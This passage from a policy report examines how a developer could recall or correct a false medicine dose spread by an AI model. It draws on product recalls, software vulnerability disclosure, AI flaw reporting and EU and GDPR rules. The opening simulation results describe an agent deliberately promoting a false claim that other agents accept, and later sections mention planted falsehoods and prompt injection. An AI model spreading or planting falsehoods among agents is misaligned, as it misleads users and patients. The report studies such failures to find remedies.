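| Reminder to think independently and judge the evidence | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| Label marking the original web pages as official | 83.4% | 80.0% |
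| Articles refuting the claim | 57.1% | 53.0% |
| Correction sent to every honest agent | 27.8% | 10.9% |

The general precautions barely helped. Refutations on the simulated web worked better, but an agent might not find them in its search or might give more weight to the older articles. Sending the correction to every agent removed the need to search for it and reduced acceptance about twice as much as the refutations did, but more than a quarter of the agents still accepted the claim. None of the four measures deleted the false articles or cleared the agents' memories, which might have worked better.

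The simulation may overstate how long a false claim about a dose would last. Its background pages never mentioned the invented things, so before the corrections the agents had no source that directly contradicted the claim. But in the invented case, the medicine's official label gives the right limit. The promoting agent also argued for its claim on purpose, whereas a model with a false belief would mostly repeat it when a question or task called for it.

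Still, withdrawing the invented model would leave its old answers in hospital notes, agents' memories and published code. The developer would have to find out who holds those answers before it could send them all a correction.

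## What do product recalls show about correcting goods already sold?

Makers of medicines, cars and toys have long had to find the people who have a faulty product. US regulators have detailed rules about whom a manufacturer must tell, how it reports progress and when it may end the recall. A model developer could borrow many of these methods. Recent recalls of car software also show that even when a fix reaches nearly every car, it can be unclear whether the fault is gone.

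### What counts as a recall

Regulators use "recall" to mean more than returning a product to the shop, and they disagree about what it covers. For *What Is (and Isn't) a Product Recall?*, Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) reviewed more than 500 papers and reports and interviewed 25 people from companies, regulators and safety groups. They report that after the Boeing 737 Max crashes, Boeing issued a "service bulletin" and the US aviation regulator a "directive", while the consumer advocate Ralph Nader called for a recall. Britain's Food Standards Agency distinguishes withdrawal, when a business stops selling a food, from recall, when customers have to return or destroy it. In Australia and New Zealand, a medicine can be recalled because it works poorly, whereas Canada and the United States require a safety problem.

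The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, has separate terms for several kinds of action. The Association of Food and Drug Officials' *RRT Best Practices Manual* (2025) excludes market withdrawals and stock recoveries from recalls. The last column of the table gives the nearest equivalent for an AI model.

| FDA term | Meaning | Nearest equivalent for a model |
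|---|---|---|
| Recall | A firm removes or corrects a marketed product that breaks the law seriously enough for the FDA to take legal action. | Any remedy for a dangerous falsehood, if such a law applied |
| Correction | The firm repairs, adjusts, relabels or destroys the product without moving it elsewhere. | A system-prompt patch or new weights |
| Market withdrawal | The firm removes or corrects a distributed product because of a minor violation or none. | Routine retirement of an old snapshot |
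| Stock recovery | The firm removes or corrects a product that it has not marketed or that is still under its direct control. | A fix before release |

An FDA market withdrawal is milder than a recall, but here "withdrawing" a model means ending access to it for any reason.

Fixing a model that answers the public would not count as a stock recovery, though a developer might argue that it would because the model never leaves its own servers. The FDA regulation, which Lexaris reproduces, also requires that the firm has released no portion of the lot for sale or use.

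Astvansh and colleagues propose defining a recall more broadly, as any action, voluntary or compulsory, that an organisation takes to prevent the use of consumer goods that are unsafe or break regulations. By that definition, a software update can be a recall even though the product stays where it is.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, objects to this use of the word. He wrote in 2014 that "the word 'recall' needs to be recalled". In 2021 Tesla updated Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, without telling owners or the car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA replied that the law requires a manufacturer to start a recall by notifying the agency. The label matters because it brings legal duties. Astvansh and colleagues also argue that a confusing variety of other terms makes consumers less likely to pay attention.

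### Medicines and medical devices

The FDA assigns each recall to one of three classes, according to how dangerous the product is. The last column of the table shows which class a recall of the invented medicine would get, under different assumptions about what happens to a patient who takes 40 milligrams a day instead of 20.

| Class | Danger from the product | When the false dose would fit |
|---|---|---|
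| I | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death | 40 milligrams can cause fatal bleeding. |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote probability of serious harm | 40 milligrams causes a day of vomiting. |
| III | Harm is unlikely | 40 milligrams is no more effective than 20, but safe. |

The FDA chooses a recall class by considering whether injuries have already occurred, which groups face the greatest risk, and how likely and serious the harm is. The false dose probably belongs in class I if a double dose can kill. The model gives 40 to nearly everyone who asks, and the dosing calculator could spread the error to people who never used the model, though some patients would notice that the label disagrees. The developer should assume class I until someone establishes how toxic the medicine is. The FDA would probably not classify the fault, since it does not normally regulate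 general-purpose chatbots.

The next step is a plan called a recall strategy. FDA's *Investigations Operations Manual* (2022) lists the strategy's three parts: how far down the distribution chain the recall extends, whether the public needs a warning, and how thoroughly the firm checks the result. A recall may stop at wholesalers, include retailers, or extend to consumers. RAPS's *North America*, a guide for regulatory staff, advises firms to warn the public about serious health hazards through the general news media or the professional press.

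In the invented case, a class I recall would have to reach patients and nurses, many of whom the developer cannot identify. In FDA practice, a customer that received the product can notify its own customers. AFDO calls this a sub-recall if the customer did not change the product. Companies that build on a model could also notify their customers, but they would have to check whether their own version gives the false dose.

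The firm then carries out effectiveness checks to find out whether recipients got the notice and acted on it. FindLaw's *Recall strategy* sets out the five levels in the federal rules. The last column is for a hypothetical developer that knows of 5,000 business customers.

| Level | Share of recipients that the firm contacts | Customers contacted out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 5,000 |
| B | More than 10% but less than 100%, depending on the case | 501 to 4,999 |
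| C | 10% | 500 |
| D | 2% | 100 |
| E | None | 0 |

These levels set how many recipients the firm contacts but do not require any particular share of them to have fixed the problem. According to the copy of the rules at Chan Robles, the firm normally does the checking itself, by visit, telephone or letter, and the FDA helps where necessary. *Monitoring and Auditing Recall Effectiveness*, an older FDA manual chapter, says that a firm may be unable to check a recall that extends to consumers.

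The firm also sends the FDA status reports. According to eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, these should give the number of recipients notified, the number that replied, the number that did not, the quantity of products returned or corrected, and the results of the firm's effectiveness checks. Counting non-replies separately stops a firm from treating an unanswered message as a success. If 4,200 of the developer's 5,000 customers confirmed that they had corrected the dose, the report would still show 800 customers whose status was unknown.

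The FDA ends a recall when the firm has made all reasonable efforts to follow its recall strategy and it is reasonable to assume that the product has been removed or corrected to a degree that fits the hazard. The firm can request this decision by submitting its latest status report and an account of what happened to the goods. It does not have to recover every unit, but it would have difficulty justifying many missing ones in a class I recall, the most serious kind.

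### Cars and consumer goods

A car manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to report it to NHTSA and write to owners, normally within 60 days. It then repairs or replaces the vehicle, or refunds the owner. Each quarter, it reports how many vehicles are in the recall and how many it has remedied. The completion rate is the share remedied. When the repair requires a visit to a dealer, many owners never go. NHTSA estimated in 2016 that about a quarter of recalled vehicles went unrepaired.

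Completion is far lower for household goods. At a 2017 workshop, staff of the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees products such as toys and furniture, put the correction rate at about 65% overall, but only about 6% for goods consumers already had. The overall figure is higher because it includes stock in warehouses and shops, which a few businesses can remove quickly. Consumers may never hear of the recall or decide a cheap product isn't worth returning.

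A developer could similarly make its results look better than they are by reporting one combined correction rate. It can correct everything in its own app, just as a shop can with goods still on its shelves. Customers' products and copied answers are more like goods already in people's homes. In a combined rate, the app's many users could hide a poor result elsewhere.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

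Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with automatic steering, and the driver has to supervise it constantly. NHTSA began investigating it in August 2021 after a series of crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) explains that investigators reviewed 956 crashes. They set aside 489 because data was lacking, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. In 211 of the remaining 467, the car hit something that an attentive driver had time to avoid. In 145, the car left a slippery road, and in the other 111, the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering. Misuse apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

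On December 12, 2023, Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 vehicles, although no component had broken. NHTSA, which had begun meeting with the company in October, blamed a mismatch between a system that did much of the driving and weak measures to keep the driver's attention on the road. Tesla sent the remedy as a software update that cars download over the air.

The update had five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists along with the regulator's concerns.

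| Problem | Remedy | Later concern |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers might not notice that steering had switched off while cruise control stayed on. | An option to start Autopilot with a single pull of the lever, so that overriding the steering ends both functions | Owners had to turn the option on, and could turn it off again, even while driving. |
| Drivers could use Autopilot off the highway. | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and signs | None specific to this part |
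| Drivers might stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot started. | Closer monitoring just after it starts | Tesla later changed the sensitivity of the monitoring and the period it covers. |
| Drivers repeatedly ignored warnings. | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns of Autopilot | None specific to this part |
| Warnings were hard to notice. | Larger text, higher on the screen, in two models | None specific to this part |

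NHTSA closed the original investigation on April 25, 2024, and on the same day opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) reports 20 crashes in cars with the remedy installed, including all three types of crash from the original investigation. In preliminary tests with the driver-monitoring camera covered, NHTSA could not find that the update had changed when the warnings began. The agency also wanted to know why Tesla had left two other updates out of the recall, one to reduce crashes on wet roads and one to reduce high-speed crashes in turn lanes.

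Phil Koopman, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of automated driving, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy". But the 20 crashes do not show whether the update made Autopilot safer, because that depends on how many miles people drove with it on. The regulator therefore asked Tesla for the weekly mileage with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the remedy. It also asked how many warnings drivers had received and whether Tesla had predicted what percentage of crashes each part of the remedy would prevent. A prediction made before the update would have let both sides compare the result with what Tesla expected.

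NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 89.7% of the recalled cars had the remedy by the end of March 2024, and 98.8% by the end of 2025. After two years, 23,728 cars still lacked it, even though nobody had to visit a dealer. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026) shows that a later Tesla update, for software that could fail to detect an unlatched hood, had reached 99.3% of cars by mid-2026.

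RecallCheck's *NHTSA Safety Defect Investigations*, an undated copy of the regulator's list, shows the inquiry into the Autopilot remedy as open, and NHTSA does not appear to have published a closing notice. Tesla has installed the update in nearly every car, but the regulator has not announced whether the update corrected the defect. A car counts towards the completion rate once it has the update, even if the owner never turns on the single-pull option.

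### Other recalls that did not settle the matter

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, controls its whole fleet and can update every car without waiting for an owner. Its cars sometimes passed school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. The company finished updating the software on all affected vehicles on November 17, 2025, a completion rate of 100%, and filed a recall three weeks later. Its cars still passed stopped school buses after the update, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy because most of the incidents it had identified happened after that date. More driving or closer attention to the problem might explain part of this, and so might new causes, which the inquiry is meant to identify.

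An ordinary software fault can also return. In September 2024, Ford recalled some Maverick pickup trucks because the rear-view camera could freeze, which shows the driver a false picture of what is behind the vehicle. Dealers updated the software, but NHTSA later received five complaints of frozen images from owners of repaired trucks, and reports from Ford. It opened an inquiry in October 2026.

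A manufacturer may also recall too few products. In 2025, several makers of trucks and buses recalled battery packs from BorgWarner because loose hardware inside could cause overheating. Volvo Trucks started with 13 vehicles and expanded its recall three times, to 174. Cummins expanded its recall from 19 battery packs to 107. Failures outside the original recalls often prompted these expansions, and NHTSA is investigating how the companies chose which products to include. Similarly, a developer that corrects the false dose in only one snapshot could learn from customers that other snapshots still give it.

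Some investigations end without a recall. In July 2026, NHTSA closed an inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing the low demonstrated hazard to drivers (Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026)). By the same reasoning, if a model gives millions of people the wrong year for a battle, a correction in the next version may be enough, while a wrong dose for a rare medicine could justify urgent action.

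### Where the comparison breaks down

A developer that runs a model on its own servers is more like Waymo than Tesla, because it can change the model for all users of its app at once. It could easily reach a 100% completion rate, but that would not show whether it had made the right amount of correction. API customers who choose their own prompts and snapshots are more like the Tesla owners who had to turn on an option. Downloaded open-weight models are harder to reach than cars, because car owners have to register their vehicles and people who download a model usually don't.

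Inspectors can open a battery pack and look for loose hardware, but a false belief has no single defective part to find and replace. Autopilot is a better comparison because its defect lay in how the system and its drivers behaved together. That may be one reason the regulator has found it hard to decide whether the remedy worked.

Traceability is a greater weakness. NHTSA asked Tesla for each car's identification number, its software version and the date it received the recall update. Medicines have lot numbers that a pharmacist can compare with a recall notice. An answer from a model usually has no such number. If a nurse copied "40 milligrams" into a patient's notes, nothing in the notes would show which model or snapshot it came from. The developer's logs might show this until they are deleted, but they don't record where people copied the text. The snapshot's name could serve as a lot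 number if customers saved it with each answer.

A repaired car is safer to drive, and a customer who returns a recalled medicine stops taking it. Correcting the model protects patients who ask later, but it doesn't help a patient who read the old answer last month and still takes the 40 milligrams a day it recommended.

There is also no agreed test of whether a fix has worked. For Autopilot, investigators can compare crashes per mile before and after the update, although they would still have to decide how large an improvement is enough. For chatbots, nobody routinely counts the overdoses that began with an answer. European law provides for recalls of some AI models, but no regulator appears to have specified which questions a corrected model must answer or what error rate is acceptable. A developer would have to decide both before it could report that a recall was complete.

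## What does software vulnerability disclosure show about reporting and patching?

Recall rules mostly cover what a manufacturer should do once it knows of a fault. The people who notice a falsehood in an AI model usually work outside the company, and they have had to publish a story, write an open letter or share the answer online. In software security, researchers and companies have spent about 30 years developing a more orderly procedure called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. It sets out how an outsider reports a dangerous fault in a program, how long the company has to repair it, and when the public hears about it.

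The procedure covers a kind of fault called a vulnerability. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation reproduces the official definition: a weakness in software or hardware that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability when someone exploits it. An attacker might use one to read private data, alter records or shut a system down.

### One flaw from report to repair

In 2025, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, found one in a Dolby audio decoder. Most Android phones include the decoder, and Google's messaging app transcribes incoming audio before the user opens the message. An attacker could therefore run code on a phone just by sending it a message. The table gives a timeline of this flaw, using dates from Google Project Zero (2026).

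| Step | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | Gives the company the details before attackers have them | Project Zero wrote to Dolby on June 26, 2025. |
| Confirmation | Establishes that the fault is real and how dangerous it is | Dolby prepared a fix but considered the danger smaller than Project Zero did. |
| Fix | Removes the fault | Google's ChromeOS had it by September 18. The team behind Google's Pixel phones received it on October 8. |
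| Deadline | Gives the company a reason to hurry | The 90 days ran out on September 24. |
| Public advisory | Tells users and other companies what is at risk | Project Zero published the details on October 15, and Dolby issued its own advisory. |
| CVE identifier | Gives everyone the same name for the flaw | CVE-2025-54957 |
| Severity rating | Helps people decide what to repair first | Android rated it Moderate and Samsung rated it Critical. |
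| Installation | Protects the user | Samsung released its patch on November 12 and Pixel on January 5, 2026. |

No Android phone had a patch until 139 days after the report. Pixel owners waited another 54 days, and the flaw was public for 82 days before their phones were patched. Project Zero partly blames Dolby's advisory, which suggested that the flaw mattered mainly in combination with others. Android's rules now classify similar flaws as Critical. Similarly, a developer that described the false dose as a minor inaccuracy would give hospitals a reason to delay correcting it.

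Google's Project Zero team sets deadlines for software companies to fix flaws because, when the companies set the timetable themselves, many fixes took more than six months and some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019). If a flaw isn't fixed within 90 days, the team publishes the details, though it allows up to 14 more days if a fix is about to arrive. If the company releases a fix in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing so that users can install it. The deadline is seven days for flaws that attackers already use. If a company refuses to fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes the details without waiting. By July 2025, it had set deadlines for 2,131 vulnerabilities, and only 95 had become public without a fix.

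Those figures count a flaw as fixed when the fix becomes available, which may be long before users have it. Willis (2025) describes an "upstream patch gap", the time between one company finishing a fix and other companies building it into their products. To shorten it, Project Zero began a trial in July 2025 in which it announces each report within about a week, naming the company, the product and the deadline but giving no technical details. The Google Project Zero tracker for these announcements was still running in November 2026 and covers reports made since June 1, 2025. Those should include the Dolby flaw, so an early alert evidently does not guarantee a quick patch.

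The CVE identifier comes from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) explains that a full entry in the US government's vulnerability database also lists the affected products in a standard form, the type of weakness, and a severity score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An organisation can compare the list of products with the software it runs. Hospitals have no comparable catalogue of model snapshots that give a wrong dose.

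### Patches that miss the cause

A patch can stop the reported attack but leave the underlying fault in place. Google Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021) reports that companies often block only the route the researcher demonstrated. Attackers can then look for another route to the same fault.

Zero-days are vulnerabilities that attackers exploit before the maker knows about them. Stone (2022) examined those from early 2022 and judged that more thorough patches and regression tests, which check new versions for old faults, could have prevented at least half. Four were variants of zero-days from the year before. Developers of the browser engine WebKit fixed another bug in 2013, but a change in 2016 undid the fix, and attackers were exploiting the bug in 2022. Over the whole year, more than 40% of the 41 zero-days found were variants of earlier vulnerabilities,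 according to The Record's *More than 40% of zero-days in 2022 were variants of previous vulnerabilities*. These figures do not show how often patches fail in general, because attackers have good reason to seek out badly patched flaws.

Incomplete patches remain a problem. In July 2025, Microsoft patched two vulnerabilities in SharePoint, its document-sharing software. Computing's *Microsoft issues emergency patches for SharePoint zero-day vulnerabilities* reports that within days Microsoft warned of attacks on flaws that the update had only "partially addressed". Microsoft then issued emergency patches and two new CVE identifiers. *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025), a notice from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists both new flaws as ways around the earlier patches. It describes them as not actively exploited, which conflicts with Computing's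 account and seems inconsistent with Microsoft's own warning.

Google made a patch of this kind when it removed the liver-test summaries for two exact searches. Correcting only the model's answer to the direct question about the dose would be another. The WebKit bug is a reason to keep every question that exposed the false dose and ask it of each new model.

### Fixes that users have not installed

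A patch protects only the organisations that install it. Verizon, a US telecommunications company that publishes a yearly study of security breaches, looked at how more than 13,000 organisations handled vulnerabilities listed in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use. In 2025 the organisations fully repaired only 26% of them, down from 38% the year before, CyberScoop reports. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. Verizon's researchers blame the number of vulnerabilities, which often leaves too little time to patch them all. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) adds that the data predate the surge in attackers' use of AI to find new flaws, so the surge cannot explain the decline.

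API customers who have to add a correction themselves are in much the same position as the organisations in Verizon's study. If hospitals took as long as those organisations to add a corrected dose to their system prompts, half of those that eventually added it would need more than six weeks. Many hospitals also buy their software from a supplier and would have to wait for it to act, as Google had to wait for Dolby.

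### Reporting duties in the European Union

Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of hardware and software to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report on an exploited vulnerability is due within 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available, and the final report on a severe incident is due within a month. Manufacturers file all of these through one website, which is described in *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

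The false dose would almost certainly fall outside these rules. According to the law firm Freshfields, an incident is severe if it affects a product's ability to protect important data or functions, or if it could lead to malicious code running on a user's system. A wrong number in an answer does neither. A model that keeps recommending invented software packages comes closer to meeting this definition, because those recommendations can lead users to malicious code.

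Staged reporting would still work for a false belief. A developer could warn its customers within a day that the model gives a wrong dose for a certain medicine, and explain the cause and the fix later.

### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

Cattell and colleagues argue that vulnerability disclosure must change before it can work for AI, because everyone expects a model to make some mistakes. A developer learns very little from one spam message that gets past a filter, for example. They propose a separate procedure for "flaws", meaning unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and limits.

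The developer first publishes a model card, a document describing what the model is for and where it is known to fail. The reporter submits sample inputs and outputs, explains how they contradict the card, and states whether the error is a one-off or systematic. The developer then checks the samples and accepts or rejects the report. If the developer rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine the developer's confidential data. If the developer accepts it, an automated system keeps the samples and reruns them periodically, since a later version may bring the flaw back.

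One difficulty is that the developer writes the card. A card that excluded factual questions, as Google's defence of Gemma did, could have put the allegation about Senator Blackburn out of scope. Cattell and colleagues address this with a "common use" clause, which brings a use into scope once enough people have adopted it, whatever the developer intended, but they don't specify how many people are enough.

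Organisers tried much of this procedure at DEF CON 32, a hacking conference. Participants received model cards and filed reports with statistical evidence, and an independent panel settled disputes. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) regard the event as proof that such reporting is feasible at scale.

They have built their own reporting form, also called FLARE-AI, after comparing 12 existing channels and consulting 49 experts. The form takes a broad view of what people should be able to report, as does *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by many of the same researchers on outside reports of AI flaws. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required. The table shows the required fields and some of the others, with entries a nurse might make about the invented medicine.

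| Field | Required | Entry for the false dose |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Yes | An identifier for the nurse |
| System | Yes | The model, its version and the hospital software that runs it |
| Type of flaw | Yes | No known injury so far; no attacker needed |
| Description | Yes | The model gives a maximum of 40 milligrams a day, but the official label gives 20. |
| Impact | Yes | Physical harm to patients |
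| Date and time | Yes | When the nurse received the answer |
| Steps to reproduce | No | The exact questions, in English and Spanish |
| Statistical evidence | No | The answer was 40 in 19 of 20 new conversations. |
| Severity and prevalence | No | High; common |
| Plans to publish | No | The nurse will tell a professional association within a month. |

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the version of the model and how the user reached it, but the system entry on most existing forms covers only the model's name. In the invented case, the version would show whether the false dose came from the current model or from an old snapshot.

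### Sending a report to every developer

Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI companies pass reports on to competitors whose models may share a flaw. Someone who finds such a flaw has to fill in a different form for each company. FLARE-AI instead produces one machine-readable report and, if the reporter agrees, sends it to several developers, security agencies and public databases. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests a similar system in which organisations subscribe to topics, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3".

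Project Zero, by contrast, normally declines to share reports with other affected organisations before publication, because it has seen sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. These are good reasons to tell few people about a vulnerability, but a leaked report that an AI model gives a wrong dose would do little damage.

Most recipients' models would probably answer correctly, since different models seldom share a stable error. But some errors appear in several companies' models, as "vegetative electron microscopy" did. A developer that receives the report can ask its own model about the dose in a few minutes, so even a small chance of finding the same error justifies sending the report.

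### Where someone could report a false dose

Most existing reporting channels were not built to handle factual errors. The table draws on Longpre and colleagues' comparison, which covers the forms as they were between July 2025 and January 2026. The last column is an inference from each channel's scope.

| Channel | What it accepts | Would the false dose fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability forms of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Security vulnerabilities in the company's own products | No |
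| OpenAI's form for reporting content | Content that breaks its policies or does not meet expectations | Possibly |
| CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University | Vulnerabilities in any company's products | Probably not |
| AI Vulnerability Database | AI failures related to security, ethics or performance | Probably |
| AI Incident Database | AI incidents and hazards, mainly from news reports | Probably, especially after press coverage |
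| FLARE-AI | Any flaw in any AI system | Yes |

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, often exclude misinformation. The CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities is unlikely to cover it either. According to CVE Board minutes, a working group has drafted guidance on when AI problems should get an identifier, but the guidance focuses on attacks such as prompt injection, in which hidden instructions take control of a model. The group also thinks most problems arise in the applications built on models, whereas a false belief is usually in the model itself.

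FLARE-AI accepts reports but cannot make developers act on them, and Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. The public databases might not alert the developer.

A channel for reporting factual errors could also attract more reports than anyone can check. Cybersecurity Dive describes a flood of AI-generated vulnerability reports, some completely wrong, that is already straining the CVE Program and its more than 530 authorised issuers of identifiers. A developer could cope better if software reran each reported question before staff read the report. The nurse would then not have to collect statistics either.

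### What changes for a false belief

Researchers keep a vulnerability private at first because the details could help an attacker. Hardly anyone could do harm by knowing that a model wrongly gives 40 milligrams as the limit, and patients and nurses who know it can check the label immediately. Project Zero sees no need to restrict public discussion of bugs that don't affect security. A developer can therefore usually announce a false belief before it has a fix. It should be more careful with the name of a software package the model invented, or with a falsehood that someone may have planted and might try to plant again.

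Ninety days would also be far too long to wait for a correction. The seven-day deadline for flaws that attackers are already exploiting is a better comparison, because the false dose reaches patients every day without any attacker. A week is enough time to change a system prompt or filter, though not to train a new model.

However, an announcement could spread the falsehood. Readers may remember the wrong figure, and because of Negation Neglect, a model trained on the notice could learn it too. The developer could announce only the model, the medicine and the correct limit, much as Project Zero's early alerts leave out technical details. But a hospital searching its records for wrong doses needs to know that the wrong figure was 40. As a compromise, the developer could send that figure directly to business customers and, where the public notice has to mention it, deny it in the same sentence.

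Software's severity ratings are harder to apply to a false belief in an AI model. CVSS mainly scores how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and how the attack affects confidentiality, integrity and availability. Its fourth version added optional safety metrics, intended for industrial equipment and connected devices, according to SecurityWeek. These metrics come closest to recording injury, but the rest of the score is still based on an attacker exploiting the flaw. FLARE-AI records harm to individuals and harm to society separately, because academics told its designers that subtle misinformation can look minor in one conversation and become serious when repeated across many.

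A developer could estimate that scale from its own records. Suppose 10,000 people a month ask the invented model about the medicine, 97% of them read 40, and one in twenty of those takes that dose, for a total of 485 people a month. The developer would know the first number roughly and could measure the second, but would have to guess the third because its logs do not record what anyone did after reading the answer.

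## Who has to be told, and does telling them undo the harm?

By the earlier estimate, 485 people a month start taking 40 milligrams of the invented medicine after reading a model's answer. They will go back to 20 only if they learn that the answer was wrong, and most of them have no reason to ask again.

### Four audiences

The developer might need to contact four groups, and its records are better for some than for others.

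| Audience | What the developer could send | How it could find them | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who received the false answer | The correct limit, the wrong figure, and what to do if they acted on it | Saved chats in its own app | Deleted chats, users without accounts, health privacy |
| Businesses that built on the model | Affected snapshots and dates, test questions, a ready-made patch | Billing and usage records | The developer may not know what each product does |
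| People the falsehood is about | Confirmation that the claim is false, what changed, how many answers repeated it | Usually only if they complain | They may never have used the product |
| Authorities | The error, its cause, its scale and the remedy | Public contact points | Few have a duty to handle such a report |

A developer's own app usually keeps chats until the user deletes them, so the developer could use software to search them for answers that contain both the medicine's name and the figure 40. The search would miss people who used the app without an account, read the answer in another company's product or heard it from a friend. API records may be deleted too soon to help. OpenAI's stated policy has been to delete most API inputs and outputs after 30 days, and some customers arrange for it to store none.

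Privacy law complicates the search for affected users. A question about a medicine can reveal an illness, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, allows companies to use health data only on narrow grounds, such as explicit consent. No regulator appears to have ruled on whether a safety notice qualifies. A cautious developer could use software to attach the correction to the old conversation without any employee reading it. The developer could also email the user to say only that an earlier answer contained an error, because naming the medicine might reveal the illness to anyone who shares the inbox.

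For API traffic, the developer typically handles the content on its customer's behalf and isn't allowed to search it for its own purposes. But it has the customer's contact details and a record of which snapshots each account called and when. It can therefore notify the customers who used the affected snapshots, and they can decide which of their own users to tell.

Businesses have good reason to want this notice, because they may have to pay for a chatbot's mistakes. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes the case of Jake Moffatt, who consulted Air Canada's chatbot after his grandmother died. The chatbot answered that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days, but the airline had no such policy. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the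 airline to pay.

People often discover by chance that a model has been repeating a falsehood about them. If one of them complains, the developer can confirm that the claim is false and count the answers that repeated it, but generally can't reveal who asked. The false claim about the dose defames nobody, but the medicine's manufacturer would want to know about it and already has channels for warning doctors and pharmacists.

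### The right to correct personal data

The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have false data about themselves corrected. A company normally has a month to respond. If it corrects the data, it must also tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. For a chatbot, a literal reading could require telling every user who read the false claim, though no regulator appears to have demanded this.

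The privacy group noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI that test the right to correction. The first, from April 2024, concerns a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to CPO Magazine's *Austrian GDPR Complaint Claims OpenAI Refuses to Correct Potentially Libelous ChatGPT Hallucinations*, noyb accuses OpenAI of refusing to correct the answer and offering only to filter or block requests tied to the name. OpenAI warns in its guidance that "we may not be able to correct the inaccuracy in every instance", as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Austria CSO files privacy complaint over ChatGPT misinformation* reports. When OpenAI can't correct an error, it suggests that people ask it to remove their personal information from ChatGPT's output.

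noyb objects that the law gives people a right to correction as well as a right to deletion, and that OpenAI can't choose between them. The wording of the law supports noyb. But a regulator that insisted on correction would have to decide what OpenAI must correct. A system-prompt patch or a web search might produce the right birthday while the wrong one stayed in the weights.

The second complaint, from March 2025, raises this problem. ChatGPT had falsely said that a Norwegian man had been convicted of murdering two of his children. OECD's *ChatGPT Generates Defamatory Falsehoods Leading to GDPR Violations* (2025) classifies this as an actual incident of harm. By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer gave that answer, but noyb argued that the false data might remain in the model.

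Neither complaint appears to have led to a published decision. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 for several GDPR violations, but the Court of Rome annulled the decision on March 18, 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*. OpenAI reviews removal requests case by case. The GDPR protects only living individuals, so a company has no such right. A patient who reads a wrong dose doesn't have it either.

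### Safety and liability rules

Other laws deal with dangerous products or severe AI incidents. The table shows how they would apply to the false dose.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Would it require a notice about the false dose? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 20: corrective action for high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | Not yet; later, perhaps for prescribing software |
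| EU AI Act, Article 55: reports of serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | Yes, to the EU's AI Office, if the dose led to a death or serious harm to health |
| EU AI Act, Article 93: requests to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | Available to the European Commission since August 2026 | Probably not |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026 | No, but a failure to correct the error could lead to compensation |
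| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | In force in California; from January 1, 2027, in New York | No |

Article 20 comes closest to ordinary recall law. A provider whose high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform distributors and the organisations that use it. The Act defines a recall as getting a system returned, taking it out of service or disabling it, so adding a line to a system prompt would be a correction, not a recall. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. A general-purpose chatbot would usually fall outside both groups. A hospital's prescribing software might be high-risk, but the duty would then fall on its maker, not the developer of the underlying model.

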